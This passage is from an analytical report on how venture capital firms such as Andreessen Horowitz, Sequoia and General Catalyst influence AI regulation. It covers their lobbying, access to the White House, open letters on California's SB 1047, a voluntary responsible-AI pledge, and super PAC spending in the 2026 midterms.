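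Venture capital firms' portfolios suggest a reason for lobbying besides AI safety rules. General Catalyst launched a policy institute in late 2024 to influence rules on AI, healthcare, defence, manufacturing and energy. The firm says the institute also helps its portfolio companies with regulation, advocacy and sales to governments. A startup that sells to hospitals or the military needs this help whatever happens to AI safety bills. The help is also what Mancur Olson called a selective incentive, because only General Catalyst's own companies receive it.

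Sequoia, by contrast, laid off its three-person policy team and closed its Washington office in March 2025, according to Mathews (2025), *Sequoia Capital to cut policy team and shutter Washington, D.C. office*. A spokesperson said the team had left the firm well placed to manage its government relationships without it. Most of the $120,000 that Sequoia reported for the first half of 2025 may therefore date from the team's last three months.

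Sequoia's stake in frontier AI was growing at the time. According to Bloomberg Law's *Sequoia's New Leaders Raise About $7 Billion for Biggest Bets* (2026), by April 2026 it had raised about $7 billion for its largest and latest investments, roughly double its previous fund of this kind, to expand its stakes in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If the size of a firm's AI holdings determined how much it lobbied, Sequoia should have expanded its policy team. It may have decided that a friendly administration made lobbying less urgent, or that Andreessen Horowitz and the developers would lobby anyway. Either would be a financial reason that its portfolio would not reveal.

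Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz both own part of OpenAI, but Andreessen Horowitz spent twelve times as much on lobbying. The lack of a deadline on Sequoia's main fund is an unlikely explanation for the difference, because Sequoia announced the open-ended fund in 2021 and kept its policy team for more than three years afterward.

Another possible reason is that Sequoia owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so taking a side on a bill could offend one of them. Andreessen Horowitz has less of this problem because it owns shares in OpenAI and xAI but has no known stake in Anthropic. Sequoia's past practice may matter just as much. Mathews describes the firm as historically neutral, even when its partners gave large sums to presidential candidates.

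Lobbying spending matches whether a firm has a policy team more closely than it matches the firm's size or holdings. Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst were expanding their teams in 2025 and spent the most, while Sequoia was closing its own and spent much less. But the two measures partly overlap, because lobbyists' pay is a large part of the spending reported by an organisation with its own lobbyists. Having a policy team indicates which firms will keep lobbying, but doesn't explain why they hired lobbyists in the first place. General Catalyst probably did so because of its investments in regulated industries. Andreessen Horowitz has similar investments in crypto, defence and health, as well as founders with strong political views, and its lobbying totals don't show which mattered more.

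Three firms are also far too few to show a reliable pattern. They can be ranked in only six ways, so a feature unrelated to lobbying would put them in the right order by chance one time in six.

### State lobbying and trade groups

Federal lobbying totals exclude spending in the states, which have passed most of the AI rules that investors fought over. According to the Revolving Door Project, Andreessen Horowitz paid a California lobbying firm $129,750 in 2023 and 2024 to oppose SB 1047, the testing and liability bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Since 2025 it has paid the same firm $360,000 to lobby on AI and other issues. In New York, it paid another firm $50,000 to lobby on the RAISE Act, an AI safety law that lawmakers narrowed considerably before the governor signed it in December 2025. It also paid that firm $20,000 for work on AI bills in the first two months of 2026.

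The firm's lobbying fees in California and New York since 2025 total $430,000, about a tenth of its federal lobbying spending over a similar period. But most of the state bills were about AI, while the federal total also covers crypto and defence, so the state fees may be a better indication of the firm's priorities. The firm has also hired lobbyists in Illinois and Texas.

If investors lobby to protect power-law returns, they should object far less to disclosure rules than to rules that could keep a product off the market. Yet Andreessen Horowitz lobbied even against SB 53, California's disclosure law. It may still have fought the stricter SB 1047 harder, but nobody outside the firm knows how much of the $360,000 went to SB 53.

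The firm also lobbied against AB 1064, a California bill to restrict children's use of companion chatbots, which Newsom vetoed in 2025. By then Google's deal had bought out Character.AI's venture investors, including Andreessen Horowitz. The firm's opposition to this kind of rule therefore continued after it sold its stake in the company most affected. It may have owned other companies that the bill would have covered, or feared that California would go on to regulate other AI products.

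Lobbying through a group is even harder to trace to a venture firm. Andreessen Horowitz belongs to the American Innovators Network, which paid a lobbying firm $10,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to work on preemption. That payment appears under the network's name. A venture firm that lobbied only through such a group or NVCA would report no lobbying of its own.

Groups with the same backer can disagree. When Illinois considered SB 315, a bill similar to New York's law, an affiliate of the super PAC Leading the Future supported it and the American Innovators Network criticised it. Andreessen Horowitz backs both organisations. The journalist Ian Krietzberg suggested that the firm was hedging its bets, but the two groups may have made their own decisions.

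Disclosures can also omit small sums. According to ProPublica, an organisation with its own lobbyists needn't report spending below $13,000 in a quarter, and a lobbying firm needn't report a client that pays less than $3,000. An investor with no disclosed lobbying may also be politically active in other ways. Y Combinator, for example, has its own political action committee, the Little Tech PAC, according to a 2026 filing with the Federal Election Commission.

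### Access to the White House

The largest omission from the lobbying totals may be advice that officials ask for. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that the firm is regularly the first outside organisation that senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides call about decisions affecting technology companies' AI plans. Their contact is Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist. The Revolving Door Project cites a former White House official who told Bloomberg that McCune can veto any AI proposal. The veto claim comes from one unnamed person, but Bloomberg Law's broader account of the firm's access draws on several current and former aides.

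McCune's salary should be part of the firm's reported spending, but the total doesn't measure how much influence the money buys. A lobbyist whom the White House calls before making a decision may achieve more in one conversation than another firm does in a year of requested meetings. Bloomberg also reported that Andreessen Horowitz helped shape the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. Defeating a bill in Congress would have left those laws in place, but the order directed federal agencies to challenge them.

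Some of the firm's influence has not involved paid lobbyists. Marc Andreessen, its co-founder, said in December 2024 that he was spending about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, helping with appointments and policy. He later joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sriram Krishnan, a general partner at the firm for four years, was a senior White House adviser on AI until June 2026. Scott Kupor, a managing partner for more than 16 years, runs the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce.

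Peter Bowman-Davis, a former engineering fellow at Andreessen Horowitz, was acting chief AI officer at the health department before joining OpenAI in March 2026. In December 2025 an office in that department proposed dropping a requirement that makers of health software disclose how they develop and test their AI tools. Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied the department, and the Revolving Door Project presents the proposal as a favour to investors like the firm. No public evidence shows that Bowman-Davis or the firm's lobbyists led to the proposal, and an administration that wanted less regulation might have made it without them.

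Other venture investors have had similar access while reporting much less lobbying. Trae Stephens, a partner at Founders Fund, helped lead the Defense Department's transition in 2016. Michael Kratsios, now the president's science adviser, previously worked for Thiel Capital, the investment firm of Founders Fund co-founder Peter Thiel. David Sacks, the founder of Craft Ventures, co-chairs the same advisory council that Andreessen joined. According to Issue One, a political reform group, Sacks sold some prominent holdings, including xAI, but he and Craft still had more than 400 investments in AI-related companies that would benefit from a moratorium on state AI laws.

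Former investors who work in government don't necessarily act for their old firms. They may have taken the job because they already believed in light regulation, and a like-minded administration has good reason to hire them. Their appointments therefore do little to show that financial interests drive policy, but they are good evidence that lobbying totals understate some firms' influence. If the comparison included access to government, Founders Fund would no longer look inactive, and the gap between Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia would probably be wider than the twelvefold difference in their reported spending.

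This kind of access depends on who is president. If a less friendly administration takes office in 2029, these firms will lose many of their contacts while their portfolios stay much the same. A sharp rise in their reported lobbying would then suggest that access had been saving them money.

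## Public letters, pledges and dissent among investors

Investors' public letters include the positions and reasons that lobbying reports usually omit. California's SB 1047 is the most useful case because investors wrote about it at length. Lawmakers also amended the bill several times, so readers can check each objection against the version available at the time.

The letters are evidence against the simplest portfolio explanation, that investors opposed the bill to protect companies they had invested in, because several of the opponents had no known stake in any company it covered.

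### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Action California and Encode Justice. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May 2024. The Assembly passed it 49 to 15 in August, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Wiener's office. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

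The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ calculations and the computing cost more than $100 million. It also applied to companies that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations at a cost of more than $10 million.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill also required yearly outside audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours.

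Developers did not need official approval to release a model. They judged the risk themselves, and the state's attorney general could sue them if they broke the rules. An earlier draft, with amendments proposed by a California State Assembly committee, came closer to licensing. From 2028, it would have required developers to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a covered model.

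A first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost, and later violations up to 30%. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, which the bill didn't cap, so a developer responsible for a disaster would have worried much more about those.

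### The investors who wrote against it

In June 2024, Andreessen Horowitz published an open letter saying the bill would stifle open-source AI. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener replied by accusing the firm and Y Combinator, which funds many very young startups, of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements". The firm's chief legal officer answered on August 2 with a 14-page letter containing 42 footnotes. In it, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI development companies.

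Y Combinator organised a letter from startups. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) counted more than 130 founders among its signatories, while ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* counted over 140 companies. An *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto had 228 signatories, most of them founders, engineers and academics. Fewer than 20 were recognisably from investment firms, including three from Andreessen Horowitz and partners at Floodgate, AgFunder and Better Tomorrow Ventures.

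On August 6, the venture industry's trade group also wrote to the chair of an Assembly committee, saying that California AI startups had raised $159 billion since 2020 and that the bill could drive some of them away (NVCA, 2024). But the group spent part of its letter attacking provisions that were no longer in the bill. It quoted a test for "hazardous capability" that the earlier committee amendments had replaced, and it described a new regulator as part of a department from which those amendments had moved it.

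Engine (2024), a nonprofit that represents startups, sent its own letter on the same day. Both groups called the bill a "Systems Act" when it was a "Models Act". They may have shared a draft or worked from the same old version, so the two letters are weaker evidence than two independent ones.

Public support for the bill came mainly from people other than investors. When the Assembly passed it, Wiener's office quoted the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and several advocates in its press release, but no investors. Some investors may have backed the bill less visibly, since a press release doesn't list every supporter.

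### Whether the bill covered startups

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the $100 million threshold was "largely meaningless" because even early-stage AI startups routinely spent more than that on training, citing the many that had raised well over $100 million. But the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model. A startup that raised $200 million and spent half of it on computing for four models would have averaged $25 million per model.

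The firm also claimed that the bill would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way. The Brookings commentary *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) attributes this claim to a misreading of the word "developer". The bill's duties applied only to companies whose own training passed one of the thresholds, so a startup that spent $50,000 adapting someone else's model had none.

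The firm was right on one point, that in August the fine-tuning rule had a minimum amount of computing but no minimum cost. If 10²⁶ calculations cost $100 million, the 3 × 10²⁵ needed to trigger the rule cost $30 million, which few startups would spend on fine-tuning. But a 90% fall in computing prices would have reduced that to $3 million. Later that month Wiener added the $10 million minimum, and the sponsors' summary, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, says no government agency could change it.

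Wiener insisted that the bill would affect only the biggest companies, and at first it might have affected none. The Assembly committee's analysis estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to fall under the bill. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the computing power used in training runs was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would grow tenfold in about 20 months.

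A successful rival to OpenAI would have outgrown the exemption, so the firm's objection makes more financial sense as a concern about a few startups that could become very large than as one about small startups in general.

### Prison and lawsuits

Y Combinator's letter warned that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. The draft required a company officer to sign a statement about the model's risks under penalty of perjury. But perjury in California means wilfully stating something one knows to be false. Wiener replied that "good faith mistakes are not perjury", and Brookings agreed.

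Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful version of the argument. It said officers would have to swear to judgments about very uncertain risks, so their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the statements less informative. That could have happened even if prosecutors never charged anyone. The August amendments replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the bill created new liability. Brookings argued that negligence law already required AI developers to take reasonable care, so the bill mostly clarified what that meant. Andreessen Horowitz answered that contracts shield software companies from many negligence claims over purely financial losses, and that the bill added state penalties and court orders to shut models down. Both were partly right. Victims of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid might already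 be able to sue, since they would usually have no contract with the developer, but the bill's audits and state penalties were new.

According to Brookings, a late amendment that Anthropic requested limited the attorney general to cases in which harm had occurred or was imminent. Even before that change, an adviser to Wiener had predicted that the state would pursue only "extraordinarily important cases", Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported.

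Two clauses in the final bill bear directly on investors' interests. The first voided any contract that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to its customers. A general partner whose startups all built on other companies' models had reason to welcome this, since it would have stopped a large developer from making those startups pay for its violations. The second required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had deliberately structured themselves to avoid paying. This slightly weakened limited liability, but an ordinary fund with a minority stake had little to fear from it.

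### Shutdown switches and open models

An open model is one that anyone may download and modify. Its developer can't switch off the copies people have downloaded, so opponents argued that the bill's shutdown requirement would make open models illegal.

Wiener said the requirement had never applied to models outside the developer's control. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, treats the opponents' claim as one of two central falsehoods in Andreessen Horowitz's campaign. Brookings judges the claim less harshly, and the bill's text supports its view. The summer draft covered copies and modified versions of a covered model only if the developer controlled them, but it set no such condition for the covered model itself. The final bill added one. The objection was therefore arguable when the firm made it in early August but wrong by the time the bill reached Newsom.

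Opponents had a better argument about a developer's responsibility for changes other people made to its model. The original developer had to take reasonable care that modified versions would not cause critical harm, unless someone else had fine-tuned the model enough to take over as the developer. The threshold for that was 30% of the amount of computing that made a model covered.

In its own analysis, the Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range. It cited leaked, possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, one 65-millionth of that number. Brookings notes that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

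"Reasonable care" is a lower standard than a guarantee, but a jury might still have decided that publishing a dangerous model was careless. A company such as Meta could have responded by keeping its largest models private. Startups that relied on free models would then have lost them, even though the bill placed no duties on the startups. Supporters could answer that a model too dangerous to publish with reasonable care should stay private. That is a good argument from the public's point of view, but the startups' investors would still bear the cost.

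### Opponents without a frontier developer

This indirect cost may explain some of the opposition from investors with no obvious stake in a frontier developer. OSS Capital, which specialises in open-source companies, and Y Combinator, whose startups mostly build on models that others have trained, could both lose from a bill that did not apply to their companies. Joseph Jacks of OSS Capital signed the letter asking for a veto.

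The link is weaker for AgFunder, which invests in food and farming technology, and Better Tomorrow Ventures, which specialises in finance. AgFunder's managing partner argued that people would leave California as filmmakers once left New York, which concerns the state's business climate more than any fund's holdings. The survey of technology founders described earlier found a similar distrust of regulation even in industries where they had no stake, so general beliefs could easily account for signatures like these.

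Frontier developers disagreed about SB 1047. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account sympathetic to the bill, reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to favor it after lawmakers accepted some of its suggestions. If investors adopted the views of the developers they backed, Andreessen Horowitz would have faced a conflict, because it has stakes in both OpenAI and xAI. It sided with OpenAI, but its general hostility to AI regulation would also explain that choice.

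The letters offer almost no support for the idea that fund deadlines drive opposition. In its September request for a veto, NVCA (2024) cited the ten-to-fifteen-year life of venture funds to show that investors are patient, and did not mention delayed exits. The omission is only weak evidence against this idea, since a lobbyist would not expect to persuade a governor by saying that a fund needs to sell its shares soon.

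Andreessen Horowitz warned that if a court shut down a large model, every startup that depended on it would lose access. This warning fits the power-law explanation better, since a fund could lose one of the few companies that produce most of its returns because another company committed a violation.

### The firm's own account of its motives

In December 2023, before SB 1047 was introduced, Horowitz (2023) announced in *Politics and the Future* that Andreessen Horowitz would support political candidates for the first time. He called the firm's partners "non-partisan, one issue voters" who would back anyone favouring an "optimistic technology-enabled future". He wanted AI to obey existing laws but opposed "regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". FLOPs are calculations, and SB 1047 would later use the number of them to decide which models to cover.

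The firm therefore objected to this kind of rule before the bill existed, but not before it invested in AI. The essay also defends crypto and calls for different regulation of biology and healthcare, fields in which the firm also invests. Both a sincere believer in technology and an investor who cared only about money would probably invest in these fields and defend them.

Horowitz's main argument is that startups need a voice of their own because large technology companies are "more interested in regulatory capture and preserving their monopolies". Marc Andreessen has likewise argued that big AI companies want rules that keep smaller rivals out. Rules can have this effect, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over far more revenue.

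The argument that safety rules favor large AI companies over startups fits SB 1047 poorly. Three of the largest AI companies fought the bill, and its duties applied only to expensive models, which should have helped smaller competitors. The argument works better for startups that expected to cross the cost threshold soon, since they would have had the same duties as Google with much less money.

The firm also argued that governments should punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone. Federal law already bans biological weapons and large cyberattacks, so in the firm's view SB 1047 added costs without much benefit. But those laws apply to attackers, usually after an attack, and don't require developers to check whether their models would help someone carry one out. Which side is right depends on whether such checks would prevent many attacks, and neither side gave an estimate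 in its letters.

Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm and one of the bill's most forceful critics, has called for policy based on evidence. But in November 2023 the firm told President Biden that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of understanding why an AI model behaves as it does, had been "resolved". Casado later retracted the claim, according to Lovely. After the veto, Casado said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate over regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*). The firm nevertheless kept expanding its lobbying.

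### The 2023 responsible-AI pledge

Another group of investors had been friendlier to AI safety a year before the fight over SB 1047. In November 2023, Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit founded by General Catalyst's chief executive, Hemant Taneja, published voluntary commitments for venture firms and startups. PYMNTS reported more than 40 signatories, including General Catalyst, Felicis, Bain Capital, IVP, Insight Partners and Lux Capital. SoftBank Investment Advisers, Mayfield and Radical Ventures also signed.

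The signatories promised to encourage their startups to build internal support for responsible AI, be open about their systems, forecast risks and benefits, test products for safety and keep improving. The wording was loose. InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* quotes a promise to "audit and test to ensure product safety". SB 1047 also included audits, but it specified what developers had to test for and let the state penalise them if they didn't comply.

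Even the pledge's supporters disagreed about its purpose. A senior official at the Commerce Department, which had commented on the drafts, told Axios that voluntary commitments could be "a bridge to regulation". Taneja told MeriTalk, a government technology publication, that the aim was "less about regulation" and more about "self-regulation, and re-establishing trust". An investor could sign for either reason, so a signature doesn't show support for binding rules.

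Felicis signed the pledge. Sundeep Peechu, who works there, later signed the letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047, listing himself as a "Concerned Citizen". These positions are compatible if he thought startups should manage the risks themselves, but he may have disagreed with his colleagues.

The signatories' holdings don't clearly separate them from the critics. Teresa Carlson of General Catalyst told the Senate that the firm had more than 600 portfolio companies, including many in defence and AI. General Catalyst led a €209 million investment in Helsing, a European military AI company, and now owns shares in Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz also invests heavily in AI and defence, yet the two firms' leaders described the technology in opposite ways. Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023) quoted General Catalyst's Taneja calling AI models "effectively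 black boxes". That same autumn, Andreessen Horowitz told Biden that the black box problem was solved.

General Catalyst and Andreessen Horowitz may differ more because of who their companies sell to than because of their shares in AI developers. General Catalyst backs many companies that sell to hospitals and governments, which want reassurance before they buy. But Andreessen Horowitz also backs health and defence companies, so customers can be only part of the reason.

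Signing also drew criticism. *Responsible Innovation Lab*, in the newsletter Ben's Bites, described the firms on the list as "getting roasted left and right", and some critics treated it as a list of investors from whom founders should not take money. A newsletter's summary of arguments on social media can't show whether any firm lost a deal. But venture firms compete for founders, and many technology founders distrust regulation, so an investor who privately favours a safety rule may stay silent while an opponent gains popularity by speaking out. If so, investors oppose such rules less widely than their public statements suggest.

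Some investors have publicly supported a binding rule. Omidyar Network, a partly philanthropic organisation that makes both grants and investments, backed SB 53, the 2025 disclosure law, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. It depends less than an ordinary venture firm on winning deals and raising the next fund, so its support is weak evidence of what typical general partners think.

### John O'Farrell's dissent

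The most prominent criticism from someone who had worked at Andreessen Horowitz came in June 2026, when the New York Times published *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy* by John O'Farrell (2026), the first general partner the firm hired. O'Farrell attacked the AI industry's election spending, which his former partners had helped to organise. He argued that the money was meant to intimidate politicians who wanted to regulate AI, and that it would provoke a public backlash.

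His complaint was mainly about methods. He accepted that bad regulation "could hobble a transformative technology" and did not endorse any particular safety bill. He also objected to election spending by the other side, including a committee backed by Anthropic executives. He wanted the industry to spend its money on teaching politicians about AI, improving public services and researching safety and job losses.

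O'Farrell's essay shows that someone can help build the firm and still reject its political strategy, but it doesn't show that people with identical financial interests disagreed. Partners who leave a venture firm often keep their carry in funds raised while they worked there, but they usually get none from later funds, so O'Farrell may have had a smaller stake in the firm's newest AI investments than its current partners do. He also no longer needed to raise money from limited partners or compete for founders, so he would have risked less by criticising the firm.

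His support for Kamala Harris in 2024 suggests another explanation, that his politics already differed from those of the firm's founders. But one critic doesn't establish a pattern. If a firm had 50 current and former partners, and each had a 2% chance of publicly criticising it for purely personal reasons, the chance that at least one would do so is about 64%. A better test would be to ask all 50 for their views and compare the answers with their earlier politics and remaining carry.

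### How much weight the letters can bear

The same selection problem affects the longer lists of names. Imagine that 20 venture firms own part of a frontier developer and 1,000 do not. If three owners and 12 non-owners sign a letter against a bill, 80% of the signatories have no stake, yet owners are more than 12 times as likely to sign (15% compared with 1.2%). The letters on SB 1047 prove that opposition extended beyond the owners of frontier developers, but not whether owners were more likely to oppose the bill, because nobody recorded the views of the investors who didn't sign.

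Signatures are also less independent than they look. At least four people appear twice on the list of 228, including Mike Maples of Floodgate. Seven signatories worked at one startup, Black Forest Labs, and six at another, Kindo. Influence can also spread through less obvious links. Lovely points out that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Fei-Fei Li's company, and that Li, a Stanford researcher, didn't mention this in her article against the bill. Members of Congress then cited similar arguments, and OpenAI cited those members.

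A long, heavily referenced letter takes more effort than a signature, but it isn't necessarily more reliable. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence than those from universities, governments and civil society groups. The study has no separate category for investors. Andreessen Horowitz included 42 footnotes in its letter, which is unusual for a business, but still misread who counted as a developer.

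Some investors continued to oppose the bill after lawmakers met some of their demands. By the end of August 2024, lawmakers had removed the threat of perjury charges, clearly excluded models outside the developer's control from the shutdown rule, and added the $10 million minimum to the fine-tuning rule. They had also exempted safety plans and audit reports from public records requests, which addressed another of Andreessen Horowitz's concerns. Anthropic became more favourable to the bill after the changes it had requested. NVCA still asked for a veto, citing compliance costs, liability and the need for consistent national rules, and three people from Andreessen Horowitz signed the letter to Newsom.

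The opponents' continued opposition suggests that the perjury and shutdown provisions had not been their main reasons for opposing the bill, although some of the campaign's most alarming claims were based on those provisions. Their opposition may have been sincere, since the bill still created liability and might still have discouraged open models.

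## Election spending by venture investors

An investor may give millions of dollars to a super PAC, whereas signing a letter costs almost nothing. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterm elections. Two partners at one firm, Andreessen Horowitz, gave about 99% of the publicly traceable venture money. If AI holdings made investors willing to pay for political campaigns, we would expect many venture firms to be among the donors.

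### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a network of political committees that tries to elect candidates who favour light AI regulation. It launched in August 2025 and planned to spend $100 million supporting friendly politicians in both parties and opposing those it saw as holding the industry back, according to Fortune (2025).

The lead super PAC collects most of the money and passes it to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. A fourth committee, Building the Future, began advertising for supporters of data centres in October 2026. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and doesn't have to name its donors.

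The network mainly wants a single federal framework that would override stronger state laws. It says it supports rules to protect children and privacy, but Common Dreams reported that its nonprofit has urged Congress to adopt a White House plan for preempting state AI laws. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes the network's position as preemption without an equivalent federal standard. If that is right, the network wants fewer rules overall as well as more consistent ones.

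The journalist Molly White tracks donors to the super PAC Leading the Future in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and again in February 2026, for a total of $50 million. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. The other disclosed gifts were $500,000 from Ron Conway, founder of the venture firm SV Angel; $250,000 from another technology company; and $100,000 from the AI search company Perplexity.

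These gifts total about $75.9 million, and three households gave 99% of it. All the large gifts arrived within six months. The lead committee reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, just before the election.

### Why the reported totals differ

Citation Needed gives a combined total of $80.8 million, about $5 million more than the sum of the gifts, probably because some money was counted twice. *Think Big*, a page in the AI publication Transformer's campaign finance tracker, shows that $24.5 million of the $25 million Think Big had raised by mid-October came from Leading the Future. The other $500,000, from Conway, was the only money from outside the network.

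The network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million left, according to NOTUS. But Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that the network's federal filings for 2025 showed only $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million left.

The higher figures include nonprofits, which don't report to the Federal Election Commission, but the nonprofits probably explain only part of the gap. If the network had received $125 million and had $70 million left, it had spent $55 million in its first few months. Its super PACs had spent only about $1.2 million of that, so the nonprofits would have had to spend almost all the rest.

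More likely, the network counted promises as money raised. The Brockmans had promised $50 million but paid only half, according to Yildirim's *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (2026). The network's claimed total then rose by about $15 million, to $140 million, in April 2026. But the lead committee alone had received $25 million that quarter, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The network had apparently counted some of this money before it arrived.

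### Whose money it was

News reports often say Andreessen Horowitz gave the $50 million. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists the two founders as individual donors and the firm as their employer. Tech Oversight (2026), a group critical of large technology companies, thinks the 2026 gifts came from the firm and appear under its partners' names. Federal rules attribute a partnership's donation to both the partnership and its partners, so both descriptions could be correct.

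In either case, the money probably didn't come from the funds that the firm invests for its limited partners. If it came from the firm's account, it was fee income or profit that would otherwise have gone to the firm's own partners.

The founders therefore bore most or all of the cost but would receive only part of any financial benefit. At a carry of 20%, the firm's funds would have to earn an extra $250 million, only about 0.24% of the $106 billion the firm manages, for the partners to recover $50 million. The donations would also have to cause that gain. If they raised the chance of a favourable federal law by five percentage points, the law would have to be worth $5 billion to the funds for the expected gain to reach $250 million.

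The Brockmans donated their own money, at no cost to OpenAI's other shareholders. Perplexity donated as a company, so all of its shareholders, including any venture funds, bore the cost.

### The groups on the other side

Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First Action in November 2025 to support candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. The group is a nonprofit with three affiliated super PACs. Jobs and Democracy backs Democrats, Defending Our Values backs Republicans, and Public First works with both parties.

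Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026. According to The Spokesman-Review, the company explained that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations that oppose these efforts". Transformer's *Anthropic* now lists two gifts totalling $40 million.

Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending the company's first gift on election advertisements. Neither organization disclosed the restriction, and many journalists assumed that the gift would pay for such advertisements. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* later revealed the restriction. The confusion probably helped Public First Action by making it look better funded for elections than it was. The gift may still have helped indirectly, because if it paid for public education that the group would have funded anyway, other donations became available for elections.

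Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million of that. The other donations, about $60 million in total, are hard to trace.

Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* and *Defending Our Values PAC* show that the nonprofit supplied about $23.3 million of the $29.2 million that the two party committees had raised by the end of September. If the nonprofit respected Anthropic's restriction, other donors, whose identities aren't public, paid for most of these committees' campaigning. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised this arrangement.

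Most of the network's known donors work in AI. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $1 million from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and about $2.2 million from five of his colleagues. An employee of Google DeepMind and an employee of Meta's AI lab also gave.

Anthropic's venture backers include Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed, General Catalyst and Sequoia. None is among the named leading donors to either network, although their partners may have made smaller gifts or given to one of the nonprofits. As shareholders, the firms bore part of the cost of Anthropic's $40 million in donations, whether or not they agreed with the company's politics. A firm that owned 1% of Anthropic would have borne $400,000.

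### What the donors own

The table shows the main disclosed donors to the two networks.

| Donor | Side | Amount | Whose money | Frontier developers owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $50 million | The founders', possibly paid through their firm | OpenAI and xAI, through the firm's funds |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | Personal | OpenAI |
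| Ron Conway | Leading the Future | $500,000 | Personal | Unclear |
| Perplexity | Leading the Future | $100,000 | The company's | None known |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million, not for elections | The company's | Itself |
| Anthropic employees | Public First's super PACs | About $3.4 million | Personal | Anthropic |

Partners at only two venture firms, Andreessen Horowitz and SV Angel, appear in these records. Leading the Future also named Joe Lonsdale, a venture investor and co-founder of the data company Palantir, as a donor. He isn't among the disclosed donors to its super PACs, so he may have given to the nonprofit or only promised to give.

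Owning part of a frontier developer doesn't predict which venture investors will donate. Sequoia and Khosla Ventures own shares in OpenAI, and Founders Fund owns part of xAI through SpaceX, but none of the three is a known donor to Leading the Future. They may have been free riding, since the network had more than $70 million and little need for their help.

The people who gave large sums chose the side that matched the developer they owned part of. The main donors to Leading the Future own part of OpenAI, and most of the known donors to Public First work at Anthropic. This fits the prediction that investors side with the frontier developer they own part of, but the sample is very small. If the Andreessen Horowitz founders, the Brockmans and Anthropic's leaders had each chosen a side at random, there would have been a one in four chance that both groups with OpenAI shares opposed the Anthropic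 group.

This explanation fits the employees at Google DeepMind and Meta less well. They supported a network associated with a competitor, probably because they agreed with its views on safety. Anthropic's employees may have donated for the same reason, since many people who worry about AI risk choose to work there.

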